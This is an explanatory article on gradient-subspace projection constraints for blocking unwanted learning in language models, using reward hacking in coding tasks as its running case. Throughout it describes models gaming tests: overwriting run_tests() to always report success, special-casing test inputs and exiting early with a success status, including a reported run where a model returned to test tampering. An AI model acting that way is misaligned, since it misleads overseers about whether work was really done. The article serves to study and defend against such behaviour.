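# Can fixed gradient-subspace constraints keep blocking unwanted behaviour as training moves the model

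## What a gradient-subspace constraint does

A gradient-subspace constraint limits the directions in which training can move a neural network's weights. At each training step, it splits the proposed weight change into two parts, one inside a chosen set of directions and one at right angles to all of them, and discards one part. Researchers have used such constraints to keep a network from losing old skills while it learns new ones (continual learning), to save memory, and more recently to keep language models from learning things their developers don't want them to learn. In this last case, the developer works out before training which directions would teach the unwanted behaviour, then removes them from every update. Removing them is simple algebra, but it is harder to tell whether this still blocks the behaviour many steps later, once the weights have moved away from where the developer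 computed the directions.

### Weights, gradients and rewards

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that recurs in this literature, has 7,615,487,488 of them, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient training methods by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the leading models at more than a trillion. A model can be pictured as one point in a space with an axis for every weight, and training moves that point.

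Training uses the gradient to change the model's weights. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a batch of data, and the gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises when each weight increases slightly. The gradient therefore points in the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, and the simplest training method takes a small step in the opposite direction.

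Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning the data contain example answers, and the loss is low when the model gives those answers a high probability. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own answer y to a prompt x, some program scores the answer with a reward R(y), and training moves the weights along

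∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) · R(y) ],

where π is the probability that the model gives to each successive piece of the answer and E is an average over prompts and answers. Each answer pushes the weights towards making that same answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. Developers often sample several answers to each prompt and subtract the group's mean reward, as Thinking Machines did, so that answers better than the average become more likely and answers worse than the average become less likely.

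This formula does not depend on how the answer earned its reward. Reward hacking, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines it, happens when a model earns high reward without completing the intended task. In a coding experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, the model reads a programming problem and writes a solution. It earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if the code passes every test. One version of the experiment also gave the model write access to run_tests(), the function that checks the solution, though no prompt suggested using that access. The model can then solve the problem, or it can replace run_tests() with a version that always reports success.

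Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard problem. Three are honest but wrong and earn 0.5 each. The fourth successfully overwrites the test function and earns 3.5. Subtracting the mean reward of 1.25 gives the overwriting attempt a score of +2.25 and each honest attempt −0.75. The next update therefore makes overwriting more likely and honest attempts less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a public environment with the same kind of loophole, and training in that environment induces reward hacking in a model with only about four billion weights.

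At any point in such a run, the behaviour gradient is the direction in weight space that would increase the overwriting fastest. A blocking constraint has to cover this direction.

### Why a few directions might be enough

Deleting a handful of directions from a space with billions of them could plausibly block unwanted behaviour, because there is evidence that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a small number of them.

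Some of that evidence comes from low-rank adapters, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each large weight matrix W that they adapted and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it: W + BA. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough where the full rank was 12,288. Thinking Machines later found that rank 1 matched the training of all weights in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. (Rank 1 is still not tiny: on a model with 8 billion weights it means about 3 million trained numbers.)

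The usual tool for finding the concentrated directions is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, ordered from strongest to weakest. If each row of the matrix is the gradient from one training example, the strongest pieces give the directions that the examples have in common. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 200 harmful requests paired with the refusals that a safe model should give. Ten directions carried 78% of the gradients' total squared length. For harmless requests with helpful answers, ten directions carried only 29%, so we can't assume that the gradients for every behaviour are this concentrated.

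### The projection, with numbers

Put the chosen directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Each column must have length 1 and stand at right angles to the others ("orthonormal" is the term for both conditions together). The constraint then replaces an update g with

g − U(Uᵀg).

The product Uᵀg measures how much of the update lies along each column of U. Multiplying by U turns those amounts back into a vector, which is then subtracted from the update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to models with seven and eight billion weights, but an example with three weights is enough to show how it works.

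Suppose the constraint removes a single direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), from a proposed update, g = (5, 5, 2). The component of g along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from g leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). This remainder has no component along u, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

All three weights still change under the projection, but the second now moves in the opposite direction. The projection keeps only one combination of the first two weights constant.

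A first-order argument suggests that this constraint should hold back a behaviour. If b is the behaviour gradient and Δ is a small change to the weights, the behaviour changes by roughly b · Δ, the amount of the change that lies along b. When b lies within the blocked directions and Δ has no component in them, the product is zero. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the step, and b has to be the gradient at the model's current weights. Sun and colleagues describe their own version of the argument as local, with no guarantee about the whole of training. The formula removes movement in both directions along u, so it also removes any update that would have made the behaviour rarer.

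### Blocking or permitting, fixed or refreshed

A blocking constraint removes the listed directions from the gradient and keeps the rest. A permitting constraint does the opposite, so in the example above it would have kept (4.2, 5.6, 0). The algebra is nearly the same, but in a model with a million weights, blocking 10 directions leaves 999,990 free, while permitting 10 leaves only those 10.

Even ten directions can be enough for substantial learning, though. Morris and colleagues built an adapter in which training adjusts a few numbers, each of which moves the model along one fixed direction. This is in effect a permitting constraint with one direction per number. With 13 directions, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2. If 13 directions, set up with random matrices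 and no knowledge of the task, can produce two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, the 999,990 directions that a blocking constraint leaves open may well include a way to learn to cheat. The experiment doesn't show that they do, since it didn't use a blocking constraint and it tested mathematics rather than test-tampering.

These counts treat a direction as a line through the space of all weights. Many methods instead work on one weight matrix at a time and restrict only one side of it, so a single "direction" covers many dimensions of that space. For example, permitting 10 output directions of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns leaves 40,960 free parameters out of about 16.8 million. Ranks quoted in different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

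The other choice is when to compute the directions. A fixed constraint keeps the directions computed before training, while a refreshed constraint recomputes them at the current weights after a set number of steps, called the refresh interval. *GaLore* (2024), a permitting method that saves memory, refreshes its directions because a single small subspace may not capture all of a long training run. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its permitted directions fixed. Published methods now cover all four combinations of permitting or blocking with fixed or refreshed directions.

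| | Fixed | Refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Chen and colleagues: delete refusal directions, but only from the gradients of harmless requests that sound risky | Sun and colleagues: delete directions that matter for general skills from safety training, with new directions every 5 or 30 steps |
| Permitting | Deng and colleagues: keep directions from a short warm-up on clean data, weighted by strength | *GaLore*: keep the strongest directions of the current gradient |

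Chen and colleagues use blocking to try to make a model refuse less often, and Sun and colleagues use it to protect good abilities from safety training. A developer who wants to prevent an unwanted behaviour can apply the same operation, but these results may not carry over.

Staleness is also harder to detect in blocked directions than in permitted ones. When permitted directions go stale, the model stops improving and the developer sees it in the loss curve. Training continues normally with stale blocked directions, and in a reward-hacking run the reward may even rise, so the developer has to look for the problem deliberately.

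### Four ways a constraint can fail

The directions can be wrong from the start. The developer computes them from examples, which may be too few or may share something other than the behaviour, such as a writing style. If the true behaviour gradient in the three-weight example is (0, 0, 1), blocking u doesn't affect movement along that gradient, and the remaining update still moves 2 units the wrong way. There may also be no set of directions that isolates the behaviour. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, disputes that safety has a linear subspace of its own.

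Even with the right directions, the optimiser, which turns the gradient into a change in the weights, can put the removed component back. Common optimisers do more than multiply the gradient by a step size. AdamW, for example, averages in earlier gradients, rescales each weight's entry separately and shrinks all weights slightly towards zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *UP-MOPD*, point out that any of these can undo a correction made to the gradient. If the optimiser doubles the first entry of the safe remainder (0.8, −0.6, 2), the result, (1.6, −0.6, 2), once more has a component along u, of size 0.48. The effect can be small in practice. Chen and colleagues found that after AdamW's rescaling, between 3.6% and 4.7% of the projected gradient's length lay back inside the blocked subspace. They had switched the shrinking off, and their measure leaves out the averaging, so the figure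 covers only the rescaling.

The behaviour gradient depends on the current weights, so it can turn away from the blocked directions as training changes those weights. Leakage is the share of the current behaviour gradient's length that lies outside the blocked subspace. Even a moderate turn can cause substantial leakage. If the behaviour gradient starts out equal to u and turns by 37 degrees, to (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), leakage is already 0.6. The blocked update moves 1.2 units along the new behaviour gradient, where the unblocked one would have moved 6.8, so the constraint still removes most of the movement but no longer stops the behaviour. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for refreshing the projection, writing that a static one "can become stale as parameters move".

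Finally, the model can learn the behaviour through other directions. *Coding or Cheating?* lists several known ways to cheat on a coding task besides tampering with the tests, including writing special cases for the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. Blocking directions computed from examples of test overwriting may do little to prevent early exits, and recomputing those directions from the same examples at newer weights would not obviously help. *From Rebound to Remedy* recorded something like this with no projection involved. From the first training step, many attempts tried to rewrite the test function but earned no reward. The model shifted to honest solutions, which also mostly failed on the harder problems, and then went back to rewriting the tests with a different strategy that worked better.

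## Choosing the directions to block

Before training starts, the developer has to turn a description such as "replaces the test function" into vectors in weight space. Researchers have several methods for this, which need different data and differ in how much the vectors cover besides the unwanted behaviour.

### Gradients on bad examples

The most direct method starts from prompts x with bad answers y and computes, for each of them,

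g(x, y) = −∇ log π(y | x).

This is the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the bad answer as the target. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses it to simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a safe model on harmful data. It also suits reinforcement learning, where an answer that overwrites the tests contributes a positive or negative multiple of g to the update, so the projection has to block the same line in either case.

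A hundred examples give a hundred vectors, and the singular value decomposition reduces them to the few directions they share. The examples need labels and should resemble what the model will write during training.

The same harmful batch can supply a second set of directions to block. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* takes a small step of length ε, to θ − εg/‖g‖, which makes the harmful answers more likely, and recomputes the harmful gradient there. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly a harmful step would make harmful answers more likely, and the method uses it to train a model in which such steps have little effect. A developer building a blocking constraint could instead add the second gradient to the blocked directions, which would block some of the directions that the behaviour gradient turns towards after a first harmful step. This is only a suggestion, since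 the experiment didn't involve blocking.

All of these gradients reflect everything about the answer, including parts unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which looks for the directions of concepts in weight space, describes the direction from a single prompt and answer as noisy because it also captures their particular wording and meaning. For example, the gradient on an answer that overwrites run_tests() also makes the model more likely to write Python and define functions, so blocking it would block part of learning to code.

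### Differences between paired examples

The usual remedy is to pair each bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt and subtract their gradients, so that whatever the two have in common cancels. With K pairs, the simplest version is

d = (1/K) Σᵢ (gᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁻) / ‖gᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁻‖,

where gᵢ⁺ comes from the bad answer and gᵢ⁻ from the good one. *Steering by Influence* also rescales each contribution to length 1 before averaging, so that no example dominates merely because its gradient is long. Stacking the differences and decomposing the stack gives several directions instead of one.

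In the three-weight model, suppose the gradient on a hacking answer is (3, 4, 5) and the gradient on an honest answer is (0, 0, 5), where the third weight has to do with writing Python in general. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction u from the earlier example. The raw hacking gradient lies at 45 degrees to u, so blocking it instead would give a leakage of 0.71 before training began. It would also remove half of the progress from an update that only improved the model's Python.

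The subtraction only works if the two answers in each pair differ in nothing but the behaviour. If every hacked answer is also shorter than the honest one, d will partly encode brevity. *HARVE* (2026), which edits reward models (networks that score answers), computes its hacking directions only from pairs in which the reward model wrongly scored the hacked answer higher. A developer could likewise keep only pairs in which the hacked answer earns a higher reward, since training will reinforce those hacks.

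*HARVE* subtracts activations rather than gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads or writes text, and they take much less compute to collect than gradients because they need no backward pass through the network. *From Rebound to Remedy* built a "shortcut" direction this way from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with code. In one pair, the speaker of one sentence plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the speaker of the other decides to fix the problem. Projecting coding attempts onto this direction separated those that hacked the tests from the others with an AUC of 97.0. (AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so 50 is guessing.) Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

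To block an activation direction v, the developer has to turn it into a constraint on weight updates. If a weight matrix's output is in the same space as v, the developer can replace the matrix's gradient G with G − v(vᵀG), so that changes to the matrix add nothing to its output along v. The matrix's original weights can still produce output along v if changes elsewhere in the network alter its inputs, so the constraint blocks only one of the ways training can affect the activation.

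### Singular vectors of a weight change

Instead of computing gradients at the starting weights, a developer can let a model learn the behaviour and look at which weights moved. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes one such recipe, called weight steering. It fine-tunes two copies of a model with low-rank adapters, one towards refusing and one towards complying, and subtracts the results. For each weight matrix, the difference decomposes as

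Δ = θ⁺ − θ⁻ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

and the u's with the largest strengths σ are candidates for blocking. For reward hacking, this means deliberately training a copy that cheats, which is expensive but feasible in a test environment.

A finished weight change usefully includes movement from late in training as well as from the first step, but it also includes everything else that the two copies learned. When *C-ΔΘ* matched methods on how often they refused harmful requests, weight steering almost always refused more harmless requests than a method restricted to selected parts of the network. So even training two copies in opposite ways on one behaviour didn't produce a direction that affected only that behaviour.

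### Eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix

Average gradients don't help a developer protect a behaviour the model already has. If a model refuses harmful requests as well as it can, no small change improves its refusals, so the average gradient of the refusal loss is zero. Some changes would still damage refusals far more than others, but the difference appears only in the loss's second derivatives.

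Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure it with the Fisher information matrix. For prompts x that call for the behaviour and answers y that the model itself writes, it is

F = E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)ᵀ ],

with one row and one column for every weight. A small change Δ to the weights then lowers the average log-probability of the good answers by about ½ ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvectors of F are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue λ that gives its sensitivity: moving a distance ε along it costs ½λε². In a two-weight example from Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the same step does nine times as much damage along the first direction as along the second. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the ones to protect.

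Nobody computes F in full for a large model, since for 7.6 billion weights it would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Springer and colleagues treated each weight matrix separately, compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers with a random matrix, and used 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. A few large eigenvalues dominated in every layer. (A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so sampling alone accounts for some of this.)

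The empirical Fisher matrix is a common shortcut that uses fixed target answers in place of the model's own. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses harmful prompts with refusals as the targets, and makes the subspace large enough to hold a chosen share of the total sensitivity. If the rows of a matrix G are the gradients from N examples, the empirical Fisher matrix is GᵀG/N, and its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of G. Decomposing the gradients of a set of refusals, as Chen and colleagues did, therefore gives the same directions as the empirical Fisher matrix on those refusals.

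The choice of examples and loss matters more than the choice of decomposition. Das and colleagues define their matrix with the gradient of the task loss, so its large eigenvalues mark the directions the new task depends on, which may not be the ones safety depends on. They tested the connection to safety separately on 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts, and found that even small weight changes along the top directions made refusals significantly less accurate. Their method penalises movement along these directions in proportion to the sensitivity, but doesn't remove it entirely.

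Springer and colleagues tested whether Fisher directions predict damage. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed ΔᵀFΔ for each final weight change Δ. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that made the model more harmful scored higher than the benign ones, with one exception. With low-rank adapters the relation was unclear, which matters because many developers use adapters.

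For reward hacking, a Fisher matrix built on honest solutions would protect the model's ability to write them. But a model can learn to overwrite tests without losing that ability, so blocking the directions this matrix identifies may do nothing to prevent it. Building the matrix on hacking answers is closer to what the developer wants, and it again means using gradients on bad examples.

### Are safety directions specific to safety?

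*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* is the most thorough negative result on this question. It covers five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. For each, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from those of the released aligned model, which was trained for helpfulness and safety. They decomposed this difference, the alignment update, and took its strongest directions as the candidate safety subspace. They repeated the work on some models with an update from safety training alone.

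In the main removal experiment, they fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, with harmful data making up 20%. They then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace and added the rest back to the aligned model. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and harmfulness by having another language model score the answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. If the subspace were specific to safety, removing that part would reduce harmfulness and keep most of the gain in mathematics.

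The first of two controls removed the same number of directions, but chose them at random from all the directions of the alignment update instead of using the top ones. The second took its directions from a matrix of random numbers.

Fine-tuning on the mixture raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's mathematics score from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. As the projection removed more of the update, both scores fell back towards their starting values. Removing the top alignment directions reduced usefulness faster than the random controls did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate, so choosing the alignment directions was if anything worse than choosing at random. The balance between usefulness and harmfulness also varied too much between models to be relied on as a defence. At one intermediate setting, the 1.5B model kept nearly half of the gain in mathematics and only a sixth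 of the rise in harmfulness, but the 7B model kept a seventh of the gain and about two fifths of the rise.

Another experiment suggests a reason, which is that any change along the top alignment directions seems to have a large effect on the model's behaviour, good or bad. The researchers fine-tuned the models on purely useful or purely harmful data and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. For Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part along the top quarter of the alignment directions gave a score of 2.34, against 1.91 for both controls, even though all three kept about the same share of the update's squared length. The top directions also helped useful training more than the controls did.

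Comparing the subspaces directly led to the same conclusion. The researchers measured subspace overlap as ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w), where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the top kᵥ and k_w directions of the two updates. If a safety subspace existed, alignment training and harmful training should both move the model within it, in opposite directions, and so overlap strongly. This pair never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. In the comparison that included the alignment update, useful and harmful training overlapped the most.

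In the two models that the researchers checked, the projection left scores on a broad knowledge test almost unchanged, and the models didn't start refusing harmless requests, so neither a general loss of knowledge nor a general tendency to refuse seems to explain the results. The pattern also held when they projected single layers of one model and when they trained another model for safety with a different algorithm.

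It is less clear how much this implies for blocking one narrow behaviour, because the experiment projects the weight change after training, whereas a blocking constraint projects every step. With fixed directions and plain gradient descent, both methods give a total weight change with no component in the blocked subspace, but the final weights can be quite different. Projecting at the end leaves no further training to compensate for what was removed. When every step is projected, each new gradient is computed at the weights the constrained training has reached, so training can recover lost usefulness through the unblocked directions, but it can also recover the harmful behaviour through them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether projecting every step would work better or worse.

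The directions also differ. An alignment update contains instruction-following, tone and much else besides refusals, and the harmful data covered many kinds of harm. Replacing `run_tests()` with a function that always reports success is a far narrower target, and a paired gradient for it might overlap much less with general learning. The paper accepts that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusals in one particular model, but disputes that such directions are specific to safety and survive further training, both of which a fixed constraint requires.

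Some later and parallel work reports more encouraging results. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) resolves conflicts between gradients during training instead of projecting at the end. Across mixtures with 5% to 25% harmful data, average harmfulness was 4.02% with this method and 49.36% with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the harmful part of an update can be separated to a useful degree, but the method works on the current gradients rather than a fixed list of directions.

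Safety directions may also exist but be hard to find in the usual coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) looks for them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. It proves, under its assumptions, that using these features can make the error in recovering the safety subspace arbitrarily small, while searching the original activations directly always leaves some error. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) makes a similar argument about weights. Freezing a fraction of the individual weights didn't preserve safety well enough, and the paper proposes looking for a better set of axes. Neither argument supports blocking the top directions of an alignment update, but directions constructed another way might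 still work.

### Sorting hacks from honest solutions

If a direction captures reward hacking, the gradients or activations of hacking answers should lie further along it than those of honest answers. In July 2026 a researcher with a single graphics card tested this on Qwen3-4B, in the public coding environment where the model can overwrite run_tests(). The researcher wanted a way to sort hacking answers from honest ones for gradient routing, a method that confines what the model learns from bad examples to a part of the model that the developer later deletes.

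The researcher built a hacking direction from about 20 synthetic pairs, each with a cheating and a clean solution to a coding problem. In the first training runs, routing with this direction brought hacking in the final model down to zero, compared with 0.323 without routing. But a direction built from pairs about vampires and werewolves also brought hacking down to zero, and a random direction left it at 0.094.

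The training set-up explained the odd result. To save time, the researcher had inserted four pre-written hacking answers into every batch for the first 30 steps, while the model wrote all the other answers. A direction could therefore separate hacks from the rest just by distinguishing inserted text from the model's own, and almost any meaningful direction did that. Without the vampire control, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence for the hacking direction.

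The researcher then removed the inserted answers, saved the first checkpoint that had produced both a hack and an honest solution, and tested how well various directions sorted the model's own answers. The score was an F-beta score,

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 0.5,

where P (precision) is the share of flagged answers that really are hacks and R (recall) is the share of hacks that get flagged. Setting β to 0.5 gives precision more weight, and a perfect sorter scores 1.

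| Where the direction was computed | Vampires and werewolves | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations between layers | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the low-rank adapter | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Output of the adapter | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

No direction from synthetic pairs reached 0.5. In the weight gradients, where a blocking constraint operates, the pairs written by the model beat the vampires by only 0.07, and the hand-written pairs did worse than the vampires. The last column comes from directions fitted to real answers with correct labels, and was meant as a ceiling. Even there, the best gradient direction only reached 0.57. (It isn't a strict ceiling, since in both adapter rows the model's own pairs did better.)

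A weak sorter could still be useful. The researcher next gave the model two adapters and started one in the hacking direction, hoping it would absorb whatever the model learned about cheating. With both adapters in place, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Deleting the hacking adapter reduced this to 0.195, a drop of about 63%. But the control with the direction's sign reversed ended at 0.22, so much of the benefit may not have depended on the sign. These were runs of 30 steps on one small model.

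Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, got much better results from gradients. Their method, GRIFT, computes the gradient of the loss on each answer, including its written reasoning, with respect to small adapters in five selected layers. It compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers and scales it to length 1 to make a "fingerprint". The k-means algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, labels one cluster as hacking based on the 16 answers nearest each cluster's centre.

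They tested this on mathematics and coding problems whose prompts contained the answer in disguised form, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model could guess. To label answers to the mathematics and coding problems, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted an answer as hacking if it then failed. On logic and code, GRIFT had an F1 score (the formula above with β = 1) of around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the better of two existing detectors. On mathematics, it scored 0.77 after 5 training steps and 0.76 after 10. A linear classifier trained on activations stayed near 0.5.

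The fingerprints also helped in training. When Wang and colleagues used GRIFT to choose which correct answers to fine-tune on, true accuracy in mathematics reached 37.1%. It was 32.0% when they chose correct answers at random, and 48.4% for a model trained with no leaks.

Both clusters still mixed honest and hacking answers, though. On the coding task at step 150, honest answers made up about 9% of the hacking cluster and only 55% of the supposedly honest one. The method also failed when hacking answers greatly outnumbered honest ones. At step 20 of the mathematics run, when 92% of answers were hacking, its F1 score fell to 0.16 because k-means tends to produce groups of similar size.

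### Why both results can hold

Both methods use a single direction. GRIFT compares a fingerprint's squared distances to two cluster centres, μ⁺ and μ⁻, and the result depends only on where the fingerprint lies along the line μ⁺ − μ⁻ in the compressed gradient space. The methods differ in where the direction comes from. Wang and colleagues fit it to real answers from the current checkpoint and fit it again at the next one. The other method takes its direction from synthetic pairs, which rely on a guess about what real hacks will look like. The July experiment also suggests that the source matters, since in the weight gradients the direction fitted to real answers did better than both kinds of synthetic pair.

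The behaviours also differed. A model that reads a leaked answer may process the whole problem differently from one that solves it. But an answer that overwrites run_tests() can contain a serious attempt at the problem plus a few lines of cheating, in which case most of its gradient would resemble that of an honest answer.

The high AUC in *From Rebound to Remedy* looks harder to reconcile with the table, because that experiment also involved overwriting tests. Part of the gap may come from the choice of score. AUC doesn't depend on how common hacks are, but precision falls sharply when they are rare, as they are early in training. An AUC of 97 is roughly consistent with a sorter that flags 85% of hacks and 5% of other answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are hacks, that sorter flags 17 hacks and 49 other answers. Its precision is then 26% and its F-beta score is 0.30, no better than the synthetic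 directions' scores. The models and the pairs also differed between the experiments, so the choice of score can't be the whole explanation.

More importantly, a direction can sort answers badly and still be useful for blocking updates. Suppose the gradient of each hack has a component of 1 along the hacking direction, plus random variation of about 3 from everything else in the answer. The direction would sort single answers badly. But an update averages over many answers, and over 100 hacks the random variation shrinks to about 0.3 while the component of 1 remains, so blocking the direction would remove a real part of the push towards hacking. A direction can also sort well but block badly if it tracks something that merely accompanies the hack, such as a distinctive comment in the code. None of these experiments used its direction in a blocking constraint, so their scores, whether encouraging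 or discouraging, are indirect evidence.

### Testing directions before training

The vampire result suggests testing whether random and unrelated directions work just as well before relying on a chosen set. They often do in experiments on steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes. *CogBias* (2026) compared learned directions for reducing cognitive biases with 100 random directions of the same length. The effects of the learned and random directions were statistically indistinguishable in all eight combinations of direction and model, so disturbing the model in any direction seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

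One random direction isn't an adequate control, because it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6 to 8 percentage points at the two strongest settings, though the learned direction still had a clearly larger effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, scaled each to the length of the real vector and kept them the same throughout. Its main results barely changed across the five.

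Random directions are too easy to beat as a control for blocking in weight space. Springer and colleagues show that a random direction in a space with n dimensions has only about d/n of its squared length inside any given subspace with d dimensions. In a model with a million weights, ten random directions would catch about a hundred-thousandth of a typical gradient's squared length. Almost any direction computed from real gradients would do better, even a useless one. A harder and more informative control uses the same number of gradients, computed in the same way, from pairs unrelated to the behaviour. Another control swaps the "bad" and "good" labels on a random half of the real pairs.

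The test takes little compute compared with a training run. The developer sets aside hacking and honest answers to the same problems. The model must have written all of them, which avoids the mistake with the inserted answers. The developer computes the average gradient for each group and measures what share of its squared length lies inside the blocked subspace. If the share is 60% for hacks and 15% for honest answers, while unrelated directions hold about 15% for both, the blocked directions are specific enough to be worth trying. If it is 60% for hacks and 55% for honest answers, blocking the subspace would mostly slow down all learning, as blocking the top alignment directions did.

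Another useful check is a short training run with the unrelated directions blocked. If hacking falls as much in that run as in the real one, the constraint probably works by making the model learn less of everything.

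## Applying the projection so that the constraint holds

Once the developer has a set of directions, the training code has to keep every update out of them. Most of the techniques for this come from continual learning, where one network learns a sequence of tasks. Ordinary training loses the earlier tasks quickly because the gradient on a new task contains no information about them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and often measure it by backward transfer,

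BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ (R_T,ᵢ − Rᵢ,ᵢ),

where Rᵢ,ᵢ is the accuracy on task i just after the network learned it, and R_T,ᵢ is the accuracy on the same task after the last of the T tasks. A BWT of −0.15 means that the earlier tasks lost 15 percentage points on average.

Continual learning protects abilities the network already has, so it is more like preserving a model's refusals than stopping a model from learning to overwrite its tests. But the projection code is nearly the same for both goals, and it can fail in nearly the same ways.

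### Recomputing the old gradients at every step

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, kept some examples from each finished task. At every training step, their method (GEM) computes the gradient gₖ of the loss on each old task's examples, at the current weights, and compares it with the new task's gradient g. If g · gₖ is zero or positive for every old task, a small step that lowers the new loss won't raise any of the old ones, and GEM leaves g alone. Otherwise it replaces g with the closest vector g̃ for which

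g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k.

Finding g̃ is a small optimisation problem with one variable per old task. GEM freezes only the stored examples and recomputes all the directions.

One test of GEM used 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over each task's data, an unprotected network had a BWT of −0.40 and ended at 43% average accuracy. GEM's BWT was −0.02 and its accuracy was 89%, which matched a network trained on all the tasks shuffled together. With only one pass, GEM's BWT was +0.05, so training on later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones.

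This improvement is possible because GEM's condition is one-sided, stopping updates that would hurt an old task but allowing updates that would help it. A blocking constraint could be one-sided too, removing the component along the behaviour gradient only when the update would make the behaviour more likely. It would then keep the components that make hacking rarer, which the full projection removes. The developer would need a direction with a meaningful sign, such as an average difference between paired examples. The sign of a singular vector or eigenvector is arbitrary, since u and −u are equally valid.

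GEM is slow because it needs a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced all of these with a single gradient g_ref, computed on a random batch from all the stored examples. When g · g_ref is negative, A-GEM uses

g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref.

A-GEM uses the blocking formula with one direction, recomputed at every step. It was about 100 times faster than GEM, needed about a tenth of the memory and had similar average accuracy. But it protects only the average over old tasks, so one task can get worse while the others improve. GEM did better on the worst-affected task.

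### Storing gradients or inputs

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, assumed that the old data are no longer available. At the end of a task, with the network at weights w\*, their method (OGD) computes the gradient ∇f(x; w\*) for a sample of 200 examples from that task, where f is the network's output for the correct class. It uses the output rather than the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network already classifies well.

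OGD then subtracts from each stored gradient its components along the earlier ones, which leaves vectors v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another. During later tasks it replaces every gradient g with

g̃ = g − Σᵢ (g · vᵢ / vᵢ · vᵢ) vᵢ.

Only g is new at each step. The stored vectors never change, and more are added only when a task is finished, so OGD is a fixed blocking constraint within any one task.

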